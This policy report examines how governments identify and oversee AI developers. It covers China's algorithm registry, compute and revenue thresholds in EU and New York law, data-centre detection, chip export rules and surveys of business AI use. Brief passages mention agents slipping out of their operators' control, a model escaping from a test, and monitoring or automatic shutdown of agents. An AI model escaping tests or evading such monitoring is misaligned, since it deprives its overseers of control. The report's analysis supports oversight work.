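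China has so far taken a different route with AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. None of the measures so far is known to create a new filing for agents, though an agent offered to the public would probably still need one as a generative AI service. In May 2026 the CAC and two other agencies named "operational loss of control" as a risk and told developers to get better at detecting and stopping agents that misbehave, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*. Officials have also begun to draft a compulsory safety standard. In November Huawei, Tencent, Alibaba and other organisations signed a voluntary pact to monitor agents as they run and shut them off automatically when something goes wrong, as Lianhe Zaobao's *华为腾讯等20机构发布AI代理自律公约* (2026) reported.

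### Did the registry make later rules faster?

The registry does not appear to be the main reason for China's speed, because most of the rules that reused it took longer to go from draft to taking effect than the recommendation rules that created it. The deep synthesis and labelling rules each took almost twice as long, and the human-like interaction rules took slightly longer. Only the generative AI measures were quicker, and they had other advantages. ChatGPT had made them urgent, and Sheehan notes that the draft covered almost the same ground as the deep synthesis rules, which the CAC had finished less than five months earlier.

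The case that the registry sped up rulemaking is stronger if the time is counted from the first sign of trouble. The Party's campaign against Toutiao reached its height in September 2017, four and a half years before the recommendation rules took effect. The deep synthesis rules came almost four years after a face-swapped video of an actress caused an outcry in February 2019. The chatbot rules took effect less than nine months after ChatGPT's release. COVID-19 explains part of the difference, because it delayed the earlier rules in 2020. But by 2023 the CAC also had a legal test for which services to cover, a working website, and companies that knew how to use it.

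The CAC could issue rules quickly even before it had done any of this preparation. In August 2019 a face-swapping app called Zao became the most downloaded in China within days, and by November the CAC and two other bodies had issued rules that covered it. Sheehan calls these rules slapdash. They were vague about which applications they covered and how to label fake videos, and the deep synthesis rules later had to address the same problems. This suggests that preparation improved the quality of Chinese rules more than their speed.

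Much of that preparation came before the registry. In early 2019 the CAC asked an industry alliance to study recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The alliance held workshops with companies and academics, drafted technical requirements, and in January 2020 began collecting descriptions of software that made or detected deepfakes. This was closer to measuring before regulating than anything the registry did. The CAC published its deep synthesis draft in January 2022, a month before the registry opened, so no filing could have informed it. Filings may have shaped later rules, but Sheehan traces the generative AI rules to ChatGPT and the public interest that followed.

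China's lawmaking system is a simpler explanation for the speed. The CAC writes a draft, sends it around its own bureaus and other ministries, takes public comments and issues the result with whichever ministries agree to sign. None of the five sets of rules needed a vote in the National People's Congress, the legislature, but a comprehensive AI law would. The State Council, China's cabinet, announced in June 2023 that it would begin preparing a draft, and Sheehan expected the registry to be particularly useful for that law. In November 2026 officials were still describing legislation as planned, according to AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), an automated digest of news reports. Priorities may have changed since 2023, but the registry hasn't sped up work on the law.

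The CAC also had unusually strong political support. Its main job is to control online content, which the Party cares about more than almost anything else in AI policy. By December 2020 it had persuaded the Party's Central Committee to list recommendation algorithms and deepfakes as problems that needed new law, so the decision to regulate was made before drafting began. A regulator in a democracy could copy the registry and still spend years debating whether to regulate.

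The evidence that the registry trained officials is mixed. When CAC staff met ByteDance to discuss its algorithms, the company's representatives had to use metaphors and simplified language. The CAC may consult more than a hundred outside experts on a single rule, which suggests that much of the knowledge is still outside the agency. The CAC's legal bureau apparently wrote the first two rules and its cybersecurity bureau the generative AI draft, so experience from one rule did not automatically pass to the people writing the next.

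Officials have had practice since then, because they or their contractors have had to assess more than a thousand services. But one lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that the CAC was struggling to keep up and was thinking of reserving the harder procedure for high-risk models. Beijing's city officials later began guiding companies through the filing one by one, and said in February 2026 that this had cut the average time to two months (GMT8 Press, *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months*, 2026). Advocates of early monitoring hope for this kind of working relationship, though its purpose here was to get products to market sooner.

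The registry probably saved the most time after a rule had been written. When the generative AI measures took effect in August 2023, the CAC already had an online form for Baidu and its rivals to fill in. Baidu opened ERNIE to the general public on 31 August, about two weeks later. Officials still had to invent the testing procedure, which was harder than providing a form. The registry probably saved no more than about half a year on any rule, since the CAC went from its first published draft to a working registry in six months.

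### What the registry leaves out

The registry collects a lot of information about content and data but apparently none about computing power. The fields that Sheehan and Du describe and the documents on Zhong Lun's list don't include training compute, the number of chips, or the data centre where a company trained its model. They don't include tests of dangerous abilities either. A company might mention these in its self-assessment, but everyone Bit Wise interviewed expected officials to concentrate on political and other forbidden content.

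Some models also fall outside the registry, because the generative AI measures exempt companies and research institutes that develop a model without offering it to the public in China. The CAC would therefore receive no filing for a system used only internally, the kind of system that California's confidential summaries are meant to cover.

China's commerce and science ministries brought training compute into Chinese policy on 16 October 2026, when they published draft export controls on AI technology. The draft would let foreigners use Chinese models online but require permission to transfer the models themselves. Its criteria include training with 10^26 operations and having at least two trillion parameters (weights), the Russian technology site CNews (2026) reported, citing Reuters. To apply these criteria, officials will need to know which models meet them, and the CAC's filings don't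 appear to include training compute. A temporary duty to register some technology transfers took effect the same day, separately from the algorithm registry.

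## How does a regulator know which developers a law covers?

China's internet regulator can find most chatbots by watching what the public uses, and companies come to it because they need its approval to launch. Laws on frontier models depend on facts that outsiders mostly can't see, such as how many operations a company used in training. Officials have to trust the company's figures or rely on an estimate.

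### Ways to draw the line

A government can apply a compute threshold before a model exists. The Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) that if officials waited to test the finished model, someone might already have stolen it. Each of the other tests requires officials to know something different.

| Test | Who uses it | What officials need to know | Earliest point at which they could know it |
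|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | EU (10^25 operations); California, New York and Illinois (10^26) | Operations used in training and later modification | When the company plans the training run |
| Revenue | The same three states ($500 million), on top of compute | Last year's sales, affiliates included | After the year ends |
| Research spending | A proposal by US scholars | The company's total AI research budget | When the company sets its budget |
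| Tested capabilities | The EU, as one ground for designating a model | Results of tests that officials trust | During or after training |
| Designation by an agency | EU | Enough about one model to justify the decision | Whenever evidence turns up |

A company can estimate the compute used to train an ordinary language model by multiplying the number of parameters (weights) by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training run, and then by six. A model with one trillion parameters that trains on 17 trillion tokens uses about 10^26 operations. Leading developers seldom publish their parameter or token counts.

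The total also depends on which work counts. New York, like California, adds later modifications to the original training run. New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026) lists fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose), reinforcement learning (training that rewards good answers) and "other material modifications". A company that uses 8 × 10^25 operations on the original run and 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning therefore crosses the states' threshold, although neither stage would cross it alone. The preamble to the EU's AI Act also counts the compute used to generate artificial training data.

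In New York, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model and "intends to use" enough compute to pass the threshold. This lets the law apply before the model exists, but only the company knows what it intends.

The revenue test determines how much a frontier developer has to do. Every frontier developer in New York must report critical safety incidents and publish a short report when it releases a model. Only large frontier developers must also publish a safety framework, register with the state and send summaries of the risks from internal use. The attorney general's penalties of up to $3 million also apply only to large developers, so a smaller company must report critical safety incidents but faces no fine under that clause if it doesn't.

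Revenue shows fairly well whether a company can afford lawyers, but it is a poor measure of whether its models are dangerous, because a company can raise a great deal of money before it sells anything. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, had raised about $3 billion by spring 2025 without releasing a product. If such a company trained a model above 10^26 operations, it would be a frontier developer, but no state register would list it.

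### How many models and companies are over the line

By June 2025, Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models, had identified more than 30 publicly announced models from 12 developers that were trained with over 10^25 operations. Companies had announced about two a month during 2024. At that pace, the total would have passed 60 by December 2026, and the actual total is probably higher because companies have kept enlarging their training runs.

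Fewer models exceed the American threshold of 10^26 operations. When Belfield wrote in September 2024, no known training run had reached it. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) that between 45 and 148 models would exceed it by the end of 2028, and that between 103 and 306 would exceed the European one. They also considered a moving threshold that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest so far, which would include only about 14 to 16 new models a year.

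There are far fewer companies than models. Belfield thought governments could concentrate on the five to ten biggest, because no start-up or university could afford the scarce chips and electricity that a leading training run needs. He admitted that his scheme would be much less attractive if better algorithms, or training across many sites, removed that barrier.

Most of these counts are outside estimates. Belfield puts GPT-4 at 2 × 10^25 operations, for example, but OpenAI declined to disclose the number. Estimators work backwards from whatever a company reveals about its chips, training time or costs. An error of a factor of two matters mainly when a model is near a threshold. If the estimate is 8 × 10^25, the true figure could be anywhere from 4 × 10^25 to 1.6 × 10^26. The model is above the European threshold either way, but nobody outside the company could say whether New York's law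 covers it.

Official lists should eventually replace some of this guesswork. In addition to the Commission's list of models with systemic risk, New York has to publish the names of the large developers that have registered.

### Asking companies to come forward

Article 52 of the EU's AI Act gives a company two weeks to notify the Commission, and that period can begin before training ends because the company already knows roughly how much compute it will use. In its guidelines, the Commission asks for an estimate accurate to within 30%.

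When a company notifies the Commission, it can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the heavier duties apply, and the company can ask for a reassessment after six months. If a company doesn't notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model itself, but it has to find out first, and for a model near the threshold it would need better evidence than an outside estimate.

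New York registers companies instead of models. The state opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), and large frontier developers have until 1 January 2027 to register. Their disclosure statement is most detailed about ownership. According to New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a private company must list everyone who owns 5% or more of it, or did in the previous five years, while a public company lists only owners of 50% or more. Each company also names three people to receive the state's questions.

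The company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or the model gets a new owner. Officials would know whom to contact, but none of the required items concerns the model. Unless the office asked for more, it would not learn how much compute a company had used, how many models it had trained or where its data centres were.

The office can fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to register or to correct false information, but only after a hearing. The clause on fines refers to "a large frontier model", a term the Act never defines, which leaves room for legal dispute. The Paypers, a trade news site, reported that a spokesperson declined to explain how the state would act against companies that do not register.

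New York may get some help from registered companies. They share the cost of running the office, so each has a reason to report rivals that haven't registered. The attorney general also announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to the National Law Review.

Rewards could also bring companies forward. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary scheme in which developers that accept supervision by private regulators get protection from lawsuits over harm their customers cause by misusing their models. Officials wouldn't have to search for participants, but the companies they most need to know about might decline. Belfield would make access to large numbers of advanced chips conditional on taking part. Companies would find that harder to refuse, but it requires a government to control who can buy the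 chips.

### Cases that don't fit

Suppose a developer releases an open model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, and another company uses 2 × 10^25 more to adapt it. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, above New York's threshold. But the Act defines a frontier developer as someone who "has used, or intends to use" that much compute, and the second company has itself used less than a quarter of that amount. Officials could argue that the original training counts towards the second company's total, and the company could dispute this. The first developer is below the threshold under either interpretation.

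The result under EU law is nearly the reverse. The original developer is covered because its training compute passed 10^25 operations. The company that adapted the model doesn't become responsible for a new one, because it used 22% of the original compute and the Commission's guidelines set the limit at a third. A business that built its product on this model could therefore be a frontier developer under New York law but only a customer under EU law.

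After others change its model, the original developer may hear about an accident late or not at all. In her signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), Governor Hochul accepted that a developer's incident report on a model modified by an unaffiliated company might describe the limits of what the developer knows.

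Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one, can give the small model much of the large one's ability for far less compute. The small model might use 5 × 10^24 operations and so fall below every threshold, even if it learned from a model that used 3 × 10^26. According to a law firm's alert on JD Supra, New York's RAISE Act, as Hochul first signed it, covered models distilled from frontier models if the compute cost more than $5 million. The present definition doesn't mention distillation.

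The old clause would have been difficult to enforce against a company that distilled another developer's model, because officials would have had to prove which model the small one had learned from. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had signs that DeepSeek had trained on its models' output, but a regulator would have needed more than a competitor's suspicion. The clause would have been more useful when a company distilled its own model, since the company would have the records. Under the present Act, a large developer that does this is still on the register but owes no transparency report for the smaller model.

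The law can cover developers based abroad, but regulators often cannot make them respond. The RAISE Act covers a model "developed, deployed, or operating" even partly in New York, wherever the company has its headquarters. A Chinese developer that publishes its weights may never deal with a customer in the state, yet anyone there can download and run the model. The revenue test also includes companies under common control. DeepSeek's founder controls a private hedge fund, so if DeepSeek passed 10^26 operations, officials would have to find out what the fund earned before they knew whether DeepSeek had to register. The EU deals with part of the problem by requiring foreign providers to appoint a representative in the Union. This gives the Commission a contact, but it does not force the provider to answer questions about compute.

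Models that never leave the company are the easiest to miss. A company must provide a transparency report only when it releases a model, and in New York giving the model to outsiders mainly for testing or further development doesn't count as a release. A large developer must still send summaries of the risks from internal use, which current guidance from the Department of Financial Services makes due within 30 days of the end of each quarter. A smaller company could train a frontier model and use it privately, and New York would have no official record of it until the company had an incident serious enough to report.

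### Rules for models or rules for companies

Ball thinks cases like these come from treating the model as the thing to regulate. Developers now update their models almost weekly, sometimes only to fix small faults, and researchers are working on systems that keep learning after release, so it will become harder to say when one model ends and another begins. A fixed threshold will also eventually cover small companies that can't afford to comply.

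Ball's best evidence is reasoning models, which improve through large amounts of reinforcement learning after their original training. He wrote that many existing thresholds would have missed them, although they were plainly among the most capable models available. The state laws partly address this by counting the computation used for reinforcement learning, but an efficient reasoning model can still stay below 10^26 operations. Ball estimates that better algorithms and cheaper computing together cut the cost of an expensive ability to about a tenth after a year.

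A law could apply to companies rather than to individual models. Its rules would then cover everything a frontier firm builds, released or not, along with its research practices and security. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), written by Dean Ball and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan and published by the Carnegie Endowment, develops this idea and suggests a company's total spending on AI research and development as the trigger. A spending trigger would cover a rich start-up with no revenue. Regulating the company would also remove the arguments over distilled and unreleased models, because its duties would not depend on the model.

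If a law covered developers based on their research spending, officials would have to check budgets instead of training runs. Private companies don't publish their research budgets, and a company that sells many products has some freedom to decide which salaries and chips count as AI research. But accountants and tax authorities deal with such questions constantly, and far more people can audit a budget than a training run.

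A spending test would miss a small, efficient company. People who worry mainly about what a particular model can do, such as help make a biological weapon, will want a rule that applies to the model wherever it goes. For those who worry about how a company handles its most powerful systems before outsiders see them, the company is the better target. The attack on Hugging Face began in an internal test, which seems to support Ball, but California's law already covered OpenAI, so a spending test would not have led to a report.

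The state laws already mix rules based on models with rules based on companies. A company counts as a frontier developer based on compute and as a large one based on revenue. The safety framework covers company-wide matters such as security and internal governance, but the only models it has to address are the company's frontier models. Extending it to everything a large developer builds would cover distilled models without changing which developers are on the register, but it would not help with small developers.

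Ball also offers a reason not to worry too much about companies below the line. He thinks watching the frontier gives a government a "preview" of what many more people will soon be able to do. If a distilled model can do next year what the largest model does now, officials who have studied the largest one will know roughly what to expect, even if they have never heard of the company that distilled it. But they still won't be able to cite a legal duty when they want that company to do something.

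### How much time a list would save

A register of frontier developers would save little time, because an official could probably name most of them from memory, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Ball argues that because so few companies build frontier systems, the law can identify them without a large increase in state capacity. Whittlestone and Clark's 2021 plan included a pilot to learn which companies policymakers would need to regulate, but the largest developers have turned out to be easy to identify.

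New York's timeline gives a rough measure of how much time a complete list of covered developers could save. Governor Hochul announced the new AI oversight office's first full-time employee on 21 September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The portal opened seven weeks later, and companies then had a little over seven weeks to register. Starting with a complete list might have saved the state those 14 or 15 weeks at most, less than a fifth of the 18 months that monitoring saves in the invented example of lead times.

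The actual saving is probably much smaller, because officials were doing other work at the same time. Staff from several departments had been preparing since the spring, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. The office also needed a secure way to receive incident reports, and legislators had fixed the starting date in any case.

The contacts on a register may be more useful than the names. If a model escapes from a test on a Saturday night, officials with three phone numbers for each developer can reach someone responsible within minutes. Without those numbers, they might lose a day. Registration also helps with enforcement, because a company that has filed as a large frontier developer will have difficulty claiming later that the law doesn't cover it. A company that has never filed can dispute its compute and revenue first, which could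 delay enforcement for months. California has no register, so when Cal OES receives nothing from a company, it can't check a list to see whether the company missed a deadline or didn't owe a report.

A list of developers would save more time if a government wanted to regulate more companies. If the threshold were low enough to include distilled models and modified open ones, no official could name every developer covered, and finding them could take longer than writing the rule. New York's register wouldn't help, because it contains only companies above both thresholds. A government that expects to lower its threshold would have to ask smaller developers for at least a name and a contact now, which would be a new burden on the companies least able to handle it.

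## How can a government find the data centres that train frontier models?

A developer that isn't on any register still has to train its models somewhere. A frontier training run uses tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks, and companies house those chips in data centres, large buildings that need their own power supply and cooling. The biggest draw as much electricity as a city. Outside researchers already find many of them using public records and satellite photographs, and a government could also use records that only it can demand.

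### Traces of a large site

Before a large data centre opens, its owner usually has to sign a power contract, connect to the grid and apply for local permits. Backup generators burn diesel, so in the United States they normally need an air-quality permit, which lists the number of generators and the power of each. Some permit applications also include blueprints and the owner's name. Chip sales are a separate source of evidence, because a handful of companies design nearly all AI chips. Epoch AI used financial reports and analysts' estimates to calculate that the AI chips sold by January 2026 had as much computing power as more than 15 million of Nvidia's H100 chips (The Decoder, *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, 2026).

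Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its researchers combine these traces. They begin with news, company announcements and other databases, then search satellite images for cooling units with large fans, rows of generators and an electrical substation, a combination that warehouses and factories don't have. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they looked for freshly cleared land there and recognised the buildings by their resemblance to an Amazon site in Indiana.

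Cooling equipment also shows roughly how much computing a data centre does, since nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. On one Google building in Omaha, the researchers counted seven cooling towers and estimated from the number and size of their fans that the towers could remove 210.5 megawatts (MW) of heat. A permit listing the towers' water flow implied almost exactly the same figure. Other estimates were badly wrong at first. For Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook one kind of cooling unit for another and got 1,500 MW, far too much for a building of that size. They now think their estimates of IT power, the electricity available to the computers themselves, are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time.

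In September 2026, Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, ranked as the largest AI data centre in operation, with about 946 MW of IT power. By 6 November, the site that Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had overtaken it with about 1,037 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). This 10% lead is much smaller than the likely error in the estimates, so nobody outside the companies can be sure which is bigger. Both will probably fall behind Fairwater Wisconsin, which should reach about 2,263 MW in 2028.

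The list is far from complete. In November 2025 it covered about 15% of the world's AI computing power, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. A year later the researchers put the share at 45%, with a plausible range of 30% to 78%. They calculate this by comparing the computing power at known sites with their estimate of all the chips sold. They concentrate on large sites that opened in 2024 or later, mostly in the United States, so much of the missing capacity is probably in smaller or older buildings and in countries that publish fewer permits. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) analysed a broader set of about 500 supercomputers, but the database that grew out of this work covers only 10–20% of the performance of the world's clusters, according to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), a technology news site.

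Grid connections may become a weaker clue. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) counted more than 350 announced projects above 100 MW and found that plans for the largest included their own off-grid power stations. Epoch AI's researchers think nearly all such sites will connect to the grid eventually. In the meantime, a gas-fired power station needs its own air permit and is hard to hide from a satellite.

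These traces also appear early. Companies have built some of the largest sites on empty land in under two years, and satellite images can show the land being cleared. A government watching for this would therefore often have more than a year's notice of where the next big increase in computing power would be, though it wouldn't know what anyone would train there.

### From megawatts to operations

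Laws set their thresholds in operations, so officials would have to estimate from a site's power how many operations it can perform. Suppose a site has 140 MW of IT power and uses only Nvidia H100 chips, released in 2022. Each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts (kW), including its share of the server and the network. Epoch AI data republished by Globaia imply a similar figure for a small site in Atlanta, about 1.5 kW per H100 equivalent. Chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so this example assumes that they achieve 35% of their top speed of 10^15 operations a second.

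- Chips: 140,000 kW ÷ 1.4 kW = 100,000
- Speed: 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 = 3.5 × 10^19 operations a second
- Time to reach 10^26: 10^26 ÷ (3.5 × 10^19) = about 2.9 million seconds, or 33 days

If the power estimate were wrong by a factor of 1.4, the true time could be from 24 to 46 days. The assumed chip speed makes a bigger difference. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers, but about twice as many with 8-bit numbers, which Epoch AI believes most frontier training runs now use. Newer chips also do more computation per watt. When Colossus 2 is finished, it should have the computing power of about 1.8 million H100s on 1,531 MW, or 0.84 kW for each H100 equivalent.

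| Contents of the 140 MW site | H100 equivalents | Days to reach 10^26 operations | Site needed to reach 10^26 in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100s, 16-bit numbers | 100,000 | 33 | 51 MW |
| H100s, 8-bit numbers | 100,000 | 17 | 26 MW |
| Newer chips, 8-bit numbers | 167,000 | 10 | 16 MW |

The last column shows a problem with using satellite images to enforce a compute threshold. A company willing to train for three months could exceed the American threshold at a site of 16 to 51 MW, but the researchers only include American sites that will reach roughly 100 MW. A site of 2 to 5 MW would be enough to exceed the European threshold of 10^25. Satellite images are good for finding the companies that build the largest models, but officials could already name those companies.

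The same electrical power supports less computing in China. The November revision in Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) lists Huawei's site at Horinger at 170 MW, with the computing power of 81,000 H100s. That is 2.1 kW for each H100 equivalent, two and a half times as much as at Colossus 2. An official who knew a building's power but not which chips it held could misjudge its computing power by the same factor.

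### What outsiders can't see

An official who finds a data centre will have its address and usually its owner's name, but the company training a model there may be a tenant. OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing power from larger companies such as Oracle and Amazon, often on secret terms. Epoch AI lists Colossus 1 as owned by SpaceXAI and used by Anthropic, whose models compete with SpaceXAI's. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) marks the user of Google's Omaha site as "speculative", even though the owner and likely user belong to the same group.

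The outside of a building also doesn't show whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions with an old one. The same chips can do both, and a large site may do both at once for several customers. Measuring power use inside the site might help. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) mentions inferring what chips are doing from external measurements. The paper describes monitoring at data centres as already technically feasible, but officials would need access to the site.

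A developer can also spread one training run over several sites. Google reported in 2023 that it had trained the first Gemini Ultra model this way. If a company divided a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations equally among three data centres, each would do 4 × 10^25, well below the American threshold. The threshold applies to the whole run, but an official looking at the buildings would have to know that they were being used to train the same model.

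Belfield suggested that auditors of the largest data centres should receive regular, anonymised reports on how customers use the centres. In one version, auditors would send a coded challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that didn't answer in time might be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor would learn nothing about the content of anyone's work. Inspectors could later check the reports against the chips on site.

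### What governments already ask for

No government channel collects all the missing facts, but several collect some of them.

| Channel | Who reports | What officials get | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data-centre energy database | Data centres with at least 500 kW of IT power | Owner, location, power capacity, yearly energy and water use | In force since 2024 |
| US electricity surveys | Utilities and power stations | Electricity sales by type of customer; details of generators | In force |
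| US cluster reports | Owners of clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second | Existence, location and computing power | Lapsed in 2025 |
| US cloud customer identification | American cloud providers | Identity of foreign customers, and their large training runs | Proposed in January 2024, apparently never finished |
| US rule on remote access to chips | Exporters and foreign data centres | Licence applications and some monthly reports | In force since 19 November 2026 |
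| Malaysian disclosure rule | Data centres in Malaysia | Imports of AI chips, and power use | Announced in November 2026 |

The European database covers sites as small as 500 kW, which is enough for only about 350 H100s, so any site that could pass the EU's training threshold in 90 days would have to report. But the database doesn't identify tenants, and most frontier training takes place in the United States.

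Officials learn much less about individual sites from American electricity surveys. The Energy Information Administration, the federal energy statistics agency, asks utilities how much they sell to homes, businesses and factories, so a data centre's use is usually hidden in the total for businesses. In early 2024 the agency ordered cryptocurrency miners, who also run buildings full of power-hungry computers, to report their electricity use, and it got emergency approval to skip the usual public comments. An industry group and a mining company sued, and within weeks the agency agreed to drop the survey and destroy the answers it had received. The survey would have been much harder to stop if the agency had begun earlier and followed the normal procedure, which is a good argument for creating reporting duties before an emergency.

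The cluster reports, part of the reporting rule that Trump's government abandoned, would have covered the 140 MW site in the example, since 100,000 H100s at 10^15 operations a second each exactly reach the threshold of 10^20. They would not have covered smaller sites. Customer identification would have given officials the tenant's name only if the tenant was foreign, so they couldn't have used it to find out which buildings OpenAI was using.

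Malaysia's plan is the only one of these to combine chips with power. Officials with figures for both wouldn't have to guess what kind of chip a site contained. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) attributes the plan to the country's trade minister.

### Renting restricted chips abroad

The newest American channel exists because of a gap in export controls. Chinese companies can't freely buy the most advanced American chips, but they could rent time on them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of these chips in the early 2020s, partly because data centres there were selling computing power to Chinese customers.

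The Bureau of Industry and Security released an interim rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), on 16 November. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows that the centre will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Online shops and social media companies that use the chips to recommend products or posts are exempt.

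The bureau sets the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the limit is about 750 H100s, which use roughly 1 MW. At the speed in the 33-day example, 750 H100s would take about 12 years to reach 10^26 operations. The rule therefore applies to customers far too small to train a frontier model. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit applies to the total across "linked data centers" that share work, so the rule also covers divided training runs.

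Chip suppliers have to find out who a data centre's tenants are. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier must get and keep records of how the data centre checks its customers, including who owns them. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the law presumes that the supplier knew about a forbidden use if the data centre refuses to provide this information. After the sale, a data centre that bought its chips for permitted customers needs a licence before renting too many of those chips to restricted customers.

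Most of these records stay with the companies until the bureau asks for them, but it will receive some information without asking. Data centres that were already serving restricted customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, and their applications should give officials a partial list of the foreign sites that Chinese companies rent. Chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence. American companies are exempt there, but the shipments must be reported every month.

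The same rule ended another source of information by abolishing the programme under which data centres could get advance approval to receive chips, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). When the programme began, Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that applicants might have to describe their customers in detail. A later version of the programme, which the department never enforced, would have required some large operators to give the bureau 60 days' notice of plans for a data centre in a new country, according to a copy of the regulation on CustomsMobile. That would have helped a government find sites before they opened.

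The rule may be legally vulnerable. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau used to advise companies that selling computing power was a service outside its rules. The bureau had also backed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it authority over such sales. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law was insufficient. The bureau now claims that the practice has been illegal since 2023. Ordinary court challenges are difficult because the export-control statute exempts most of the bureau's decisions from the usual judicial review. But if the bureau lost, it could no longer require the customer checks that depend on this authority.

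### Using energy and export records for AI

Officials can't always give the records they hold to an AI regulator. The strictest limits apply to data collected for statistics. When an American agency promises to use respondents' answers only for statistics, federal law forbids it to use them for regulation or law enforcement without the respondent's consent, and an employee who discloses them can go to prison. The energy agency collects some of its data under such promises and publishes other data. An AI regulator could use the published data, but it rarely identifies a particular data centre.

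In the EU, the Commission runs both the energy database and the AI Office, so sharing data between them looks easier. The 2024 regulation on the database requires the Commission and member states to keep each data centre's figures confidential, and the public sees only national and European totals. The regulation doesn't clearly say whether energy officials may pass the figures to the AI Office. If the Commission used them to fine a company, the company would probably contest the fine.

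Export records are easier to share within the American government, because the Bureau of Industry and Security and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models, both belong to the Commerce Department. The law generally keeps licence information from the public, but committees of Congress can ask for it. On 19 November the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee released records of approvals for nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, which named companies including Tencent, with 150,000 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Such disclosures may make developers less frank in their own confidential reports. State agencies such as New York's new AI office have no general right to see federal export files.

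Even where sharing is legal, the records are hard to combine. Energy reports cover a building over a year, export records cover a shipment, and AI laws apply to a model or a company. A 33-day training run takes up about 9% of a year, so it would barely show in a site's yearly total. European data centres report each calendar year's figures by the following May, so officials would get the figures covering a January 2026 run about 16 months later.

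The records would be more useful for checking what developers report. The AI Act already requires developers to document how much compute they used, how long training took and how much energy it consumed. If a company said it had trained a model at a particular European site, the AI Office could check whether the site had enough power and use chip makers' and distributors' shipment records to confirm that the chips were there. Barnett and colleagues think shipment tracking is technically ready now, unlike chips that report their own location, and want governments to begin soon.

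A government could download a list of the largest data centres from Epoch AI, whose data are free to reuse, in a day. Learning who rents them takes legal authority, which has come slowly. The US Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud providers to check their customers in January 2024, and the rule it issued 34 months later covers only customers from China and other embargoed countries.

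## What do official statistics on AI use tell policymakers?

Governments can learn how many businesses use AI far more easily than who is training a model in which data centre, because statistical offices already survey businesses. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to track AI adoption in each sector, and the US Census Bureau has asked businesses about it since September 2023. The bureau's headline figure for AI use nearly doubled in late 2025, mainly because it changed one phrase in a question.

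### How the Census Bureau counts

The Census Bureau asks about AI in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which grew out of a pandemic survey of small businesses. According to the bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026), the sample is about 1.2 million businesses in six panels of roughly 200,000. Each panel answers every 12 weeks for a year, so the bureau has new answers every two weeks. It publishes them by sector, by state and for the 25 largest metropolitan areas.

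About one in ten of the businesses surveyed replied in late 2025, an average of about 20,000 responses per round, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026). If businesses that use AI were more likely to reply than others, the survey's estimate of AI use would be too high. Of those that replied, 10–11% said they didn't know whether their business used AI.

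Until November 2025, the US Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". The share that said yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% two years later. On 17 November 2025, the bureau began asking whether a business had used AI "in any of its business functions". The share that said yes was about 18% by the end of the year and about 22% by July 2026.

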